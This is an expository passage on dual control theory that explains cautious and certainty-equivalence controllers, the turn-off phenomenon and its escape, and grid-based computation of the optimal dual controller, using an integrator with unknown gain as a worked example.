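# Cautious Control, Turn-off and Approximate Dual Control

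## Controlling a system whose parameters are still being learned

Dual control deals with systems whose parameters are unknown at the start. The controller has to estimate them from the system's responses while steering the system, and its inputs determine how informative those responses are. Feldbaum posed the problem in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). The exact solution can be computed only for very small cases, so engineers have mostly worked with simpler controllers. One of these, the cautious controller, reduces its inputs when its estimates are poor. Small inputs yield little information, so the estimates may stay poor and the inputs small. Engineers named this loop turn-off around 1970, and many later designs aim to prevent it.

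### An integrator with unknown gain

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. A very simple plant is enough to show nearly everything that matters here:

x(k+1) = x(k) + b u(k) + e(k)

The state x(k) is the deviation from a target at time step k, such as the difference between some quality of the paper leaving a paper machine and its set point. The input u(k) is the controller's adjustment at that step. The noise e(k) is a random disturbance, independent from step to step, with mean zero and variance 1. The gain b is the change in the state produced by one unit of input. If u(k) is zero, the state keeps its old value and the disturbances accumulate in it; engineers call such a plant an integrator. The controller measures x(k) exactly before it computes u(k), and using measurements to set the next input is called feedback.

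Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, computed the dual control law for this plant with a constant b. Cervin (1998), in *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, studied the case where b changes over time.

The usual performance measure is quadratic. The controller should minimize the expected sum of x(k)² over the steps of interest. Squaring is mathematically convenient, and it also has an industrial justification. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, points out that a customer accepts a batch if no more than a given fraction of the product falls outside the agreed limits. A manufacturer who reduces the variance of a quality variable can therefore move its set point closer to the limit without raising the risk of rejection, and save raw material or energy. Many versions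 of the measure also penalize u(k)². The running example omits this penalty, so any restraint in the input comes from uncertainty alone.

When the gain b is known, the input u = −x/b cancels the deviation x, so the next state consists only of noise and the expected cost of the step is 1, the lowest any controller can achieve. For example, if b = 0.5 and x = 2, the input is −4.

### How the belief about the gain changes

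Now let the gain b be unknown, and let the controller's belief about it be a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance s. If m = 0.5 and s = 1, b has about a 31% probability of being negative, in which case a correction based on the mean would push the state the wrong way.

After applying u and measuring the new state, the controller can form the difference z = x(k+1) − x(k) = b u + e. Both states are measured exactly, so z is a noisy observation of b multiplied by a number that the controller chose itself. Bayes' rule multiplies the old density of b, proportional to exp(−(b − m)²/2s), by the likelihood of the observation, proportional to exp(−(z − b u)²/2). The exponent of the product is again quadratic in b, so the new belief is again Gaussian. Reading off the coefficient of b² gives the reciprocal of the new variance:

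1/s_new = 1/s + u², and therefore s_new = s/(1 + s u²)

The mean moves in proportion to the innovation, the difference between the measurement and its prediction:

m_new = m + [s u/(1 + s u²)] (z − m u)

*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) gives these formulas for a slightly more general scalar plant, with the noise variance set to 1.

The new variance depends on the old variance and the input u but not on the measurement z, so it is known before the input is applied. The measurement affects only the new mean. If s = 1, an input of −4 leaves a variance of 1/17, about 0.06, and an input of −0.8 leaves 0.61. A zero input leaves the variance at 1, because the next state is then the old state plus noise and does not depend on b.

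If the gain wanders, the usual model is b(k+1) = b(k) + w(k), where w is a second, independent noise with variance q. The update gains a term:

s_new = s/(1 + s u²) + q

When the parameters drift, the variance of their estimates can rise as well as fall. Åström acknowledges that this model is not very realistic, because it assumes that the parameters vary randomly but that the statistics of this variation are known. He adds that the theoretical problem is no easier when the parameters are constant.

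### The dual effect, and a plant that lacks it

The input in this example moves the state and also changes how uncertain the controller will be afterwards. An input that does both has a dual effect. The idea came from Feldbaum, and *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1974) linked it to active adaptation, in which a controller chooses inputs partly to learn about the system. A controller can adapt this way only when its input has a dual effect.

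Many uncertain plants have no dual effect. Suppose b is known but the controller measures x(k) with an error of variance 1, so the uncertainty is in the state. Let P be the variance of the state estimate after a measurement. During the next step, the input shifts the estimate by a known amount, b u, and the disturbance adds 1 to the variance. The next measurement reduces the variance to (P + 1)/(P + 2). This calculation doesn't involve u, so P settles at about 0.62 regardless of the input.

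The same holds for all problems with known linear dynamics, linear measurements, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost (LQG problems). Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, notes that the variances in these problems enter the optimal cost but the control cannot influence them, so experimenting would be pointless. The running example differs because it contains the product b u. When b is unknown, the plant multiplies the uncertainty in b by the input.

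### Certainty equivalence, caution, probing and excitation

A certainty-equivalence controller treats its current estimates as exact. In the example, it replaces b with m and applies u = −x/m. For LQG problems, this method is optimal when the state estimate replaces the true state. Engineers also use it in adaptive control, where the unknowns are parameters, but there it is not guaranteed to be optimal. In the university lectures *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, Ritschel (2026) calls the principle an assumption made for convenience.

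How badly the assumption can fail is easy to compute. The expected squared next state is

(x + m u)² + s u² + 1

With x = 2, m = 0.5 and s = 1, the certainty-equivalence input is −4. This makes the first term zero and the second 16, for a total of 17, whereas zero input would give a total of 5. The input is right if the gain is 0.5, but otherwise it may be far too large or have the wrong sign. It is also very informative, reducing the variance from 1 to 0.06, although the rule is not designed to do this.

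In the same 1974 paper, Bar-Shalom and Tse considered plants with known linear dynamics, quadratic cost and an arbitrary, possibly nonlinear sensor. They claimed that certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if the control has no dual effect on the covariance of the state. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in one half of the proof. Absence of a dual effect does imply certainty equivalence, but the converse fails. Their counterexample uses a sensor that measures only the sign of the state, and only at every second step. The initial state estimate is zero, so the certainty-equivalence input is zero, which is also the input that minimises the later cost of uncertainty. Certainty equivalence is therefore optimal even though the input influences the uncertainty. A dual effect is a reason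 to look for something better than certainty equivalence, but it does not prove that something better exists. Neither version of the theorem covers an unknown gain directly, because a plant with the gain counted among its states is no longer linear. For an unknown gain, the argument has to rest on the comparison of 17 with 5.

Caution means reducing the input because of present uncertainty. It comes from the term s u² in the expected cost above, which penalises input in proportion to that uncertainty. In the example, a cautious controller, which minimises the expected cost of the next step only, applies an input of −0.8, while the certainty-equivalence controller applies −4.

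Probing means choosing an input partly for the information its result will provide. When the state is exactly on target (x = 0), both controllers apply zero input. An input of 1 would raise the expected squared next state from 1 to 2.25 but halve the variance of the gain from 1 to 0.5. In *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, Bar-Shalom (1985) distinguishes caution, which responds to current uncertainty, from dual control, which also acts on the uncertainty that will exist later.

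Excitation is variation in the input that makes the parameters estimable. For a constant gain, the reciprocal of the estimate's variance grows by u² at every step, so the variance goes to zero only if the sum of the squared inputs grows without limit. An input that shrinks as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on never reaches zero, but its squares add up to only about 1.64, and a variance that starts at 1 levels off near 0.38.

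Persistent excitation is a stronger requirement. In the example, it requires some window length and some positive constant such that, over every window of that length, however late, the squared inputs add up to at least the constant. With drift, it is clear why late windows matter. With q = 0.1, the variance settles at about 0.37 if the input keeps a size of 1, and at about 3.2 if it keeps a size of 0.1.

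When several parameters are unknown, the data must also vary in every direction of parameter space. Suppose the coefficient on the old state is also unknown, so that x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k) + e(k), and the controller always applies u(k) = −g x(k) with a fixed g. The state then obeys x(k+1) = (a − b g) x(k) + e(k). The data therefore determine only the combination a − b g, not a and b separately, no matter how long the record is or how much the signals vary.

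### Feedback laws and closed-loop laws

Ordinary regulation produces some excitation. If the controller's estimate in the example has settled at m = 0.5 and is correct, the controller corrects a fresh disturbance of variance 1 at each step, so its squared input averages 4. This input provides a good deal of information, although the controller did not plan for any of it. Tse calls such learning "accidental" and uses the idea to distinguish two kinds of control law that the earlier literature had confused.

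A feedback law, in his sense, depends on the dynamics of the plant, the measurements so far and the statistics of those measurements. A closed-loop law also depends on what the controller will be able to measure in future and how noisy those measurements will be. Most engineers use the two terms as synonyms, and both laws use feedback in the everyday sense. But only the closed-loop law sets the present input by taking into account that more measurements are coming and that this input will affect how useful those measurements will be.

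Certainty equivalence is a feedback law, and so is a more elaborate scheme that Tse discusses, open-loop feedback optimal control. At each step, the controller computes a whole sequence of inputs as if no further measurements would arrive, applies the first input, then takes a measurement and starts again. Planning many steps ahead therefore does not make a law closed-loop unless the plan also accounts for what will be learned from future measurements.

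This requires a probability description, made beforehand, of how later measurements will change the belief, not knowledge of the future. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, call this preposterior analysis, a term borrowed from statistics. In the running example, the new mean m can't be predicted because it depends on z, but the variance after the next step is certain to be s/(1 + s u²). A closed-loop controller can therefore compare inputs by the variance they will produce before it applies one.

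Every feedback law is formally a closed-loop law that does not use some of the information available to it, so the best closed-loop law has an expected cost no higher than that of the best feedback law. In LQG problems the two costs are equal, because the optimal closed-loop law is itself a feedback law.

### Feldbaum's problem

For the running example, Feldbaum's problem is to find the closed-loop rule for u(0), …, u(N−1) that minimises the expected value of x(1)² + … + x(N)². Each input may depend on all states measured and all inputs applied up to that moment, and the expectation is over the noise and the initial belief about b. The past matters only through three numbers, x, m and s, which form the hyperstate, the plant's state plus the controller's belief about the unknown parameters. In *Dual control theory. II*, Feldbaum (1960) derived the general form of the optimal algorithm, first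 for open-loop systems and then for closed-loop ones. In today's terms, the solution satisfies a Bellman equation over the hyperstate.

In *Dual Control and Identification Methods for Avionic Systems*, a report for the United States Air Force, Tse, Tether and colleagues (1972) restate Feldbaum's insight in engineering terms. The control signal has to both steer the plant towards its objective and reveal the unknown parameters. These purposes may conflict, and the best control divides its energy between them. Tse and colleagues also complain that Feldbaum illustrated the theory with a static example, which makes it hard to picture dual control of a system that evolves over time.

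In the example, control and estimation largely agree at x = 2, since any input big enough to bring the state down also provides information about the gain. They conflict near the target. Ritschel describes the conflict as one of signal size, because good control calls for small signals and good estimation for large ones. At x = 0, an input of 1 adds 1.25 to the expected squared deviation but lets the controller correct future disturbances better. If the next step is the last, that benefit is zero and the controller should apply no input. If hundreds of steps remain and the gain hardly drifts, the controller accepts the extra deviation once and may use the knowledge at every later correction. A rule that counts only the next step applies zero input at x = 0 in both cases.

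## Deriving the cautious controller and recognising turn-off

### Minimising the next squared state

The expected squared next state in the running example, (x + m u)² + s u² + 1, is a parabola in u. Its minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

2m(x + m u) + 2s u = 0

Solving for u gives the cautious law:

u = −m x/(m² + s)

The cautious input is the certainty-equivalence input, −x/m, multiplied by m²/(m² + s). This factor depends only on the ratio of the variance to the squared mean. The controller applies half the certainty-equivalence input if the standard deviation of the gain equals its mean, and about 1% if the standard deviation is ten times the mean.

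Substituting the cautious law into the expected cost gives x² s/(m² + s) + 1. For x = 2, m = 0.5 and s = 1, this is 4.2, compared with 17 for certainty equivalence and 5 for no input. The cautious controller does much better than certainty equivalence here, but only slightly better than leaving the plant alone.

Klenske and Hennig derive the law with an extra cost U u² on the input. For this plant, the result is u = −m x/(U + m² + s), where the variance s is added to the penalty U. A cautious controller therefore behaves like a certainty-equivalence controller whose input penalty increases with its uncertainty about the gain. Klenske and Hennig trace the idea to work by Dreyfus in 1964.

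Wieslander and Wittenmark (1971), in *An Approach to Adaptive Control Using Real Time Identification*, built an adaptive controller this way at the Lund Institute of Technology in Sweden. They treated the unknown parameters as extra states and chose a model structure that kept the estimation problem linear. Sarris and Athans (1973), in *Optimal Adaptive Control Methods for Structurally Varying Systems*, describe the method as choosing the control at every step as if the next step were the last. Wieslander and Wittenmark compared it only with no control, which is a weak test, though control under uncertainty can fail it. Computation was not an obstacle, since the estimator used 220 memory cells on the institute's process computer and ran in 23 milliseconds for a second-order model, according to Åström (1971) in *Final Report for Project Process Control 1970-1971*.

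### Several unknown parameters

Industrial models usually have more than one unknown coefficient. A common form is

y(t+1) = b u(t) + φᵀθ + e(t+1)

where y is the output, φ lists numbers known at time t, such as earlier outputs and inputs, and θ holds their unknown coefficients. Let w be the target for y, and let r be the output that the controller predicts for zero input, which is φᵀ times the estimate of θ. As before, b has mean m and variance s. The errors in b and in φᵀθ may be related, so the derivation also needs their covariance, c. The expected squared distance from the target is

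(m u + r − w)² + s u² + 2c u + terms without u

and its minimum lies at

u = [m(w − r) − c]/(m² + s)

Ritschel gives this law in matrix form. Rathousky (2014) derives a cautious controller for ARMAX models, in which disturbances may be correlated from one step to the next.

The covariance can greatly affect the control. In the plant x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k) + e(k), with both a and b unknown, a long period under the fixed feedback u = −g x may show that a − b g is zero. It is then known that a = g b, although b itself may be very uncertain. In this case r = g m x and c = g s x, and the cautious law reduces to u = −g x. The controller keeps the old feedback at full strength however large s is, because that feedback is known to work. A simplified version that stored only the variances and dropped c would multiply the same feedback by m²/(m² + s). Independent drift in a and b gradually weakens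 the effect of the covariance.

Åström notes in his 1975 survey that the cautious law becomes the certainty-equivalence law when the variance of b is zero. The covariance c is then also zero. Uncertainty about the other coefficients does not produce caution on its own, because it raises the expected cost by the same amount for every input.

The two laws can agree and both be wrong. Ritschel points out that if the covariance shrinks to zero around a wrong estimate, both controllers apply the same wrong input. If the estimate is right but its variance is still large, certainty equivalence applies the ideal input and the cautious controller applies too little. Caution lowers the average cost over the possible parameter values, but for some of those values it does worse than certainty equivalence.

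### How caution stops the learning

The table compares gain estimates of 1 and 0.1 when x = 1, s = 1 and the gain drifts with variance q = 0.02 per step.

| | m = 1 | m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious input | −0.5 | −0.099 |
| Gain variance after the cautious input | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Expected squared next state, cautious | 1.5 | 1.99 |
| Certainty-equivalence input | −1 | −10 |
| Gain variance after that input | 0.52 | 0.03 |
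| Expected squared next state, certainty equivalence | 2 | 101 |

With m = 1, the measurement lowers the variance by more than the drift raises it. With m = 0.1, the measurement lowers the variance by just under 0.01 and the drift adds 0.02, so the variance is higher at the end of the step than at the start. If the state and the estimate stay about the same, this higher variance makes the next input slightly smaller still, a process called turn-off.

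Each decision in the loop is the best one for its own step. An input of −10 would remove almost all uncertainty about the gain, but it would raise the expected squared next state from 1.99 to 101. An input of −0.5 would lower the gain's variance to 0.82 and raise the expected squared next state to only 2.15. The cautious law rules out even this smaller experiment because it minimises only the expected squared next state.

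According to Klenske and Hennig, as the variance becomes very large, the input tends to zero, the uncertainty stays where it was, and the system never learns or acts, even when the state is large. This is correct as a limit for a fixed state, but we can be more exact for the integrator. When s is large, the input is close to −m x/s, and the measurement lowers the variance by about m²x², regardless of s. The variance falls overall if m²x² exceeds the drift q, so a large enough deviation restarts learning.

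The estimate of the gain can also collapse. Wittenmark (1971), in *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*, studied the phenomenon through linearised equations. Åström summarises the outcome as a linear stochastic difference equation with random coefficients, and adds that there had been earlier reports of turn-off. A linearisation of the running example has the same form. When m is small compared with the standard deviation of the gain, u ≈ −m x/s, and keeping only terms of first order in m in the update of the mean leaves

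m(k+1) ≈ [1 − x(k) e(k)] m(k)

A gain estimate of exactly zero stays at zero, because the controller applies no input and learns nothing. A small estimate is multiplied at each step by the random factor 1 − x e, so it typically shrinks if the average logarithm of |1 − x e| is negative. For Gaussian noise with variance 1, this holds as long as |x| stays below about 1.56, so a small estimate tends to become smaller near the target. This happens because the estimator cannot distinguish a chance correlation between the tiny input and the disturbance from a real effect of the input.

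### Escape

For s = 1 and q = 0.02, the variance stays constant if

u² = q/[s(s − q)] = 1/49

so |u| has to exceed 1/7, or about 0.143. With m = 0.1, the cautious controller applies about 0.099 units of input per unit of deviation, and it reaches 1/7 when |x| is about 1.44. Beyond that point the variance falls again. Hughes and Jacobs (1974), in *Turn-off, Escape and Probing in Non-linear Stochastic Control*, treated this escape together with turn-off.

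When the controller is nearly off, disturbances accumulate in the integrator and produce the necessary deviation. From x = 1, the next state has about a one in three chance of passing the threshold of 1.44, though the controller still learns very little from a state just above it. Suppose the disturbances have carried the state to 5, the true gain is 0.5, and no further disturbances arrive. Still allowing for drift in its calculations, the controller then proceeds as follows.

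| Step | State x | Estimate m | Variance s | Input u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.99 |
| 2 | 4.26 | 0.32 | 0.47 | −2.37 |
| 3 | 3.07 | 0.45 | 0.15 | −3.93 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 0.49 | 0.07 | −1.78 |

The input grows eightfold while the deviation shrinks, because every measurement raises the estimate and lowers the variance, and both changes allow a larger correction. Real escapes from turn-off are less smooth. For example, a disturbance above 0.45 during step 0, which has a probability of about one in three, would make the estimate negative, and the controller's next correction would push the state further from the target.

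Turn-off on an integrator always ends eventually, because the state drifts until the deviations are large enough to end it, but a stable plant may never drift that far. If the plant is x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + b u(k) + e(k) and the controller knows the 0.5, the uncontrolled state has a standard deviation of only about 1.15. The linearised calculation then gives an average shrinkage in m of about 10% per step, so turn-off can last indefinitely. Turn-off also does less harm here, because the output variance rises from 1 to only 1.33.

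### Drifting, small and sign-changing gains

Drift makes old estimates of the gain less reliable. With q = 0.02, fifty steps without any input add 1 to the gain variance, which is enough to take a controller from a precise estimate to the uncertain one in the examples above. If the gain is constant, the variance cannot rise, but learning can be slow. With x = 1, m = 0.1 and s = 1, the variance falls in one step only to 0.99. Ritschel therefore recommends the cautious controller for constant or almost constant parameters and considers it unsuitable for time-varying systems in general. Even with a constant gain, the input can still die out on the stable plant above, because the linearised equation for m does not contain q.

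A gain estimate is dangerous when it is small relative to its uncertainty. Its absolute size means little because it depends on the input's units. For a given state and variance, the cautious input is largest when |m| equals the standard deviation of the gain. Below that value, a smaller estimate leads to a smaller input. Certainty equivalence instead applies more input as the estimate approaches zero, which degrades control but cannot go unnoticed. The escape threshold, roughly √q/|m| when s is large compared with q and m², also rises as the estimate shrinks.

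A gain that changes sign combines both difficulties. As it moves from 0.5 to −0.5, it passes through zero, where no controller can influence the state. A cautious controller that tracks the gain accurately applies almost no input there, so it learns almost nothing. The gain may then grow again with the opposite sign while the estimate stays near zero. With m = 0.1 and s = 1, the estimated probability of a negative gain is 46%, and a controller that looks only one step ahead makes almost no correction.

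Åström and Wittenmark (1971), in *Problems of Identification and Control*, found a similar limit for certainty equivalence. According to Åström, they showed that treating least-squares estimates as exact can give good control of a plant with constant unknown parameters if the initial estimates are reasonably good, but can fail badly when the parameters change rapidly, for example when the gain can change sign. Switching between cautious and certainty-equivalence control therefore does not remove the difficulty of a rapidly changing gain.

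Sternby (1978), in *Turn-off Reduction for the Cautious Regulator*, says that the cautious controller is easy to derive and seems to work well in many cases, but calls the possibility of turn-off a serious drawback.

### Caution and certainty equivalence in simulation

Sarris and Athans compared several controllers that learn from past data but do not choose inputs to improve future learning. Their plant was y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + noise, with a and b both unknown. Each experiment had 20 runs of 30 periods, starting from y = 3, and the cost was the sum of y² + 0.3u². The table gives the average cost per run. Two of the controllers left out the 0.3u² term when choosing u, although the cost still included it.

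| Controller | Constant a, slow trend in b | Random walks in a and b | Trends and jumps in a and b | Constant a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters known | 20.2 | 29.5 | 19.7 | 16.4 |
| Certainty equivalence, ignoring the input charge | 93.4 | 5,185 | 273 | 47.5 |
| Cautious, ignoring the input charge | 61.3 | 23,584 | 31.3 | 27.4 |
| Certainty equivalence over the whole horizon | 20.2 | 626 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
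| Uncertainty counted over the whole horizon | 20.2 | 64,009 | 20.8 | 18.3 |

Comparing the two controllers that ignored the input charge gives the cleanest test of caution. Caution lowered the cost in three of the four experiments, by almost a factor of nine when the parameters jumped. When the controllers counted the charge and planned over the whole horizon, allowing for uncertainty made almost no difference in those three experiments, because the charge already penalised the large inputs that caution would have prevented. A one-step cautious controller that counted the charge scored 20.5, 22.0 and 20.6, slightly worse than certainty equivalence over the whole horizon, but its shorter planning horizon may explain the difference.

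The random-walk experiment had several of the dangerous features. The gain b started at 0.083 and changed with a standard deviation of 0.1 per period, so it could easily change sign. Every controller without knowledge of the parameters did badly, and the two that allowed for uncertainty did far worse than their certainty-equivalence counterparts. The results don't establish that turn-off was the cause. The coefficient a made the plant unstable for half of the period, and Sarris and Athans describe the parameter estimates in this experiment as quite satisfactory, which they would not be if the controller had stopped learning. Averages over 20 runs of an unstable plant can also depend on one or two very bad runs.

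### Signs of turn-off in logged data

Turn-off is easier to recognise in the record of a single run than in an average. An engineer can look for four signs:

- The input stays small while the output is away from its target. In the scalar case, the ratio of the actual input to −x/m shows how strongly caution is acting. It is 0.5 in the first column of the turn-off example and 0.01 in the second.
- The variance of the gain estimate rises, or stays high. It can rise only if the estimator allows for drift or discounts old data. An estimator that assumes constant parameters may report a comfortable variance while the real gain has moved.
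- The output drifts, with deviations of the same sign lasting for many steps. On a stable plant this sign may be no more than a modest rise in output variance.
- A burst of input follows a large deviation, the gain estimate moves quickly, and its variance drops. The plant then behaves normally until the next episode.

In an earlier edition of his lectures, Ritschel describes the damping of the input as occurring in periods, so a short record may contain only part of the cycle.

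Prediction errors are a poor indicator of turn-off. In the running example, their variance is 1 + s u², which is only 1.01 during turn-off with u = −0.099. When the input is this small, the next state can be predicted well even if the gain is unknown. Ritschel recommends comparing the accumulated squared tracking errors, squared inputs and squared residuals with their expected values. During turn-off on an integrator, the tracking errors are too large and the inputs too small, while the residuals look normal.

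An actuator that has actually lost its effect produces a similar record. If the gain is close to zero, the cautious controller's small inputs are appropriate, and passive data cannot distinguish this case from one in which the controller has stopped using an effective actuator. Only a sufficiently large input can distinguish them, and most remedies start from this fact.

### Bursting and incomplete learning

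Certainty-equivalence controllers can also alternate between quiet periods and sudden bursts, though through a different mechanism. Engineers call this behaviour bursting. Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.5 in the plant with two unknown parameters. Under the correct feedback, u = −2x, the data determine only a − 2b. An estimator that discounts old data gradually loses the information that separates a from b, and the two estimates can drift together from 1 and 0.5 to, for example, 0.1 and 0.05. Their ratio is still 2, so control remains good and does not reveal the drift.

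The feedback has become very sensitive to estimation errors, though. If noise raises the estimate of a by 0.15, the ratio jumps from 2 to 5, and each step multiplies the state by 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5. The output then oscillates with growing amplitude. With the original estimates, the same error would have raised the ratio only to 2.3, which is harmless. The large signals contain plenty of information, so the estimates recover and the output settles again.

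The two mechanisms can be told apart in a log by what precedes the burst. Before a turn-off burst, the output has drifted away from its target and the controller has barely responded, whereas before a certainty-equivalence burst the output is close to its target and the controller corrects every deviation at normal strength. The burst then consists of overcorrections, usually with alternating signs. A cautious controller that tracked the covariance between a and b would have stayed at u = −2x as long as the data still determined a − 2b.

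Incomplete learning is a third way to fail to find the right parameters, and it requires neither drift nor caution. Anderson and Taylor (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates in Control Problems*, simulated a simple rule for the model y = α + β u + e with constant α and β. After each observation, the rule fits a line to all the data by least squares, then chooses the input at which the line reaches the target. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated Least Squares in Multiperiod Control*, showed that when the inputs are restricted to an interval, the rule can settle on a wrong input with positive probability.

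For example, let α = −0.2 and β = 0.2, with a target of 0, permitted inputs from 0 to 3 and noise of variance 1. The correct input is 1. Suppose the first trial, at u = 0, gives 0.9 instead of its mean of −0.2, an error of 1.1 standard deviations, which is not unusual. If the next trial, at u = 3, gives 0.4, the fitted line slopes downwards and reaches zero at an input of 5.4. The rule therefore applies the largest permitted input, 3, again. Further trials there improve the estimate of the output at 3, whose true mean is 0.4. As long as their average stays between 0 and 0.9, the fitted slope remains negative and the rule keeps applying an input of 3.

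The record does not look like turn-off. The input is large and constant, and the variance of the slope estimate levels off at about 0.11. The output misses its target by 0.4 on average but does not drift. This plant has no memory, so disturbances do not build up into the deviation that ends turn-off on an integrator.

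## Computing the optimal dual controller for a small problem

The optimal dual controller is the benchmark for every approximation, and for the integrator with unknown gain an ordinary computer can find it.

### The Bellman equation on the hyperstate

The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. Let Vₙ(x, m, s) be the lowest expected sum of the next n squared states from the hyperstate (x, m, s), with V₀ = 0. A controller with n steps left pays for the next state and then continues as well as it can from the hyperstate it reaches:

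Vₙ(x, m, s) = min over u of { (x + m u)² + s u² + 1 + E[Vₙ₋₁(x′, m′, s′)] }

This is the Bellman equation. The expectation E is over the innovation, which has variance D = 1 + s u². If ζ is a standard normal random number, the innovation is √D ζ, and the plant equation and the belief updates given earlier become

x′ = x + m u + √D ζ

m′ = m + s u ζ/√D

s′ = s/D + q

The same random number moves both the state and the estimate, so they have to stay together in the expectation.

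With one step left, V₀ is zero, so the cautious law is optimal and V₁ = 1 + x² s/(m² + s). At every earlier step, the controller also takes Vₙ₋₁ into account, which depends on how much it will learn from the input.

### Two steps by hand

Suppose that two steps remain and the gain is constant, so q = 0. Inserting V₁ gives the expected cost of a first input u:

J(u) = (x + m u)² + s u² + 2 + E[ s(x + m u + √D ζ)² / ((m√D + s u ζ)² + s) ]

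The fraction is a ratio of two quadratics in ζ, because the second input depends on an estimate that is still random when the controller chooses the first. Its average over the normal distribution has no formula in elementary functions, but a program can compute it to any accuracy. Longer horizons make the expectations harder to compute because, as Klenske and Hennig point out, the functions inside them are ratios of polynomials whose degree rises with the number of steps.

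One case is simple enough to follow on paper. Let the state be on target, x = 0, and let the sign of the gain be completely open, m = 0 with s = 1. Then

J(u) = u² + 2 + (1 + u²) E[ζ²/(1 + u²ζ²)]

For small u, the expectation is about 1 − 3u², since the average of ζ⁴ is 3, and the total expected cost is about 3 − u². The input adds u² to the cost at the first step and another u² at the second, where there is a larger deviation to correct, but the better estimate reduces the cost by 3u². Zero input is therefore a local maximum of the expected cost. Numerical integration puts the minima at u = 0.28 and u = −0.28, where the cost is 2.97 instead of 3.00. Both signs are equally good because the controller has no information about which direction the input will push.

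The reduction in cost is small because only one correction can use the new knowledge. A cautious controller that starts from this hyperstate applies zero input forever, so its expected cost over N steps is N(N + 1)/2. Over ten steps that is 55, compared with 10 for a controller given a known nonzero gain.

The table gives four cases with s = 1. The second input is always the cautious one, which is optimal at the last step.

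| State x | Estimate m | Cautious first input | Two-step cost | Best first input | Two-step cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | ±0.28 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 4.96 | −0.52 | 4.79 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.80 | 8.41 | −1.24 | 8.05 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.30 | 2.21 | −0.30 | 2.21 |

When the estimate is three standard deviations from zero, the optimal law is practically the same as the cautious law. At x = 2 and m = 0.5, it applies about 1.5 times the cautious input, which is still far smaller in magnitude than the certainty-equivalence input of −4. At x = 1 and m = 0.1, where turn-off begins in the earlier example, it applies five times the cautious input.

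That second row also has two minima, but their costs differ. The lower minimum is at −0.52. The other is at +0.34, with a cost of 4.91, and between them the cost rises to 4.98 near zero. According to the estimate, a positive input pushes the state away from the target. The input of +0.34 still has a lower two-step cost than the cautious input because it gives more information about the gain.

Two minima make the optimal law discontinuous. If m stays at 0.1 while x passes from slightly positive to slightly negative, the deeper minimum changes sides, and the best input jumps across zero. A numerical descent search may also stop at the shallower minimum. Klenske and Hennig drew random gains and disturbances, calculated the two-step cost of each draw as a function of the first input, and averaged the curves. The average also had minima on either side of zero. They knew of no successful use of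 this sampling method for longer horizons when the state is continuous.

### More steps on a grid

For longer horizons, the usual method stores V in a table:

1. Choose a grid of values for x, m and s, and fill the table with V₁ from its formula.
2. At each grid point, try inputs across the whole permitted range, on both sides of zero.
3. For each input, replace the average over ζ by a weighted sum over a few values, for example the eleven whole numbers from −5 to 5. Each value leads to one new hyperstate.
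4. Look up the future cost of each new hyperstate. It will usually fall between grid points, so interpolate between the neighbours.
5. Store the lowest total and the input that produced it. The completed table is V₂, and the same procedure turns it into V₃, and so on.

The heavy calculation happens before the plant runs and produces a lookup table of inputs, which the controller uses during operation. The table's accuracy depends on the grid, the interpolation and the treatment of hyperstates outside it. An error in one table passes into all the tables computed after it.

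For a constant gain, a change of units removes one dimension. Let μ = m/√s be the estimate in standard deviations, and let v = √s u be the rescaled input. The updates become

x′ = x + μ v + √(1 + v²) ζ

μ′ = μ√(1 + v²) + v ζ

and s has disappeared. The optimal v depends only on x, μ and the number of steps left, so an engineer can draw the whole law as a map with two axes. In the same units, the cautious input is −μx/(1 + μ²) and the certainty-equivalence input is −x/μ. All three laws agree where |μ| is large. They differ most near μ = 0, where the optimal law probes. If the gain drifts, the ratio q/s matters too, and the third dimension comes back.

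Åström and Helmersson presented a dual law for the constant gain and a representation that makes it easy to compare dual control with cautious and certainty equivalence control. They also reviewed the numerical difficulties of solving the Bellman equation.

### Counting the dimensions

The table grows quickly with the number of unknown parameters. A Gaussian belief about p parameters needs p means and p(p + 1)/2 variances and covariances. One parameter needs two numbers, two parameters need five, and four need 4 + 10 = 14. With ten grid points per dimension, four parameters give 10¹⁴ cells, so a single table takes 800 terabytes at eight bytes per cell.

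This count leaves out the plant itself. A second-order model with four unknown coefficients,

y(t+1) = a₁y(t) + a₂y(t−1) + b₀u(t) + b₁u(t−1) + e(t+1)

also needs the two latest outputs and the previous input, which brings the table to 10¹⁷ cells. Some cells are superfluous, because not every set of numbers is a possible covariance matrix, but ten points per dimension is a coarse grid. A fifth parameter would add six dimensions and multiply the table by a million, so faster computers move the limit by very little.

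Fourteen numbers are enough only if the belief stays Gaussian. According to Åström, this happens, for example, when the controller measures every state exactly and the noise is Gaussian. If the measurements contain errors, the joint belief about states and parameters is generally no longer Gaussian, and the exact hyperstate is a whole probability distribution. Åström writes that the 1960s enthusiasm for nonlinear stochastic control ended in despair mainly because V was so difficult to store. In his 1975 survey, he puts the limit for numerical solution at one unknown parameter, or two at most. Bar-Shalom and Tse therefore approximated the Bellman equation instead of tabulating its solution.

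### The problems that researchers solved

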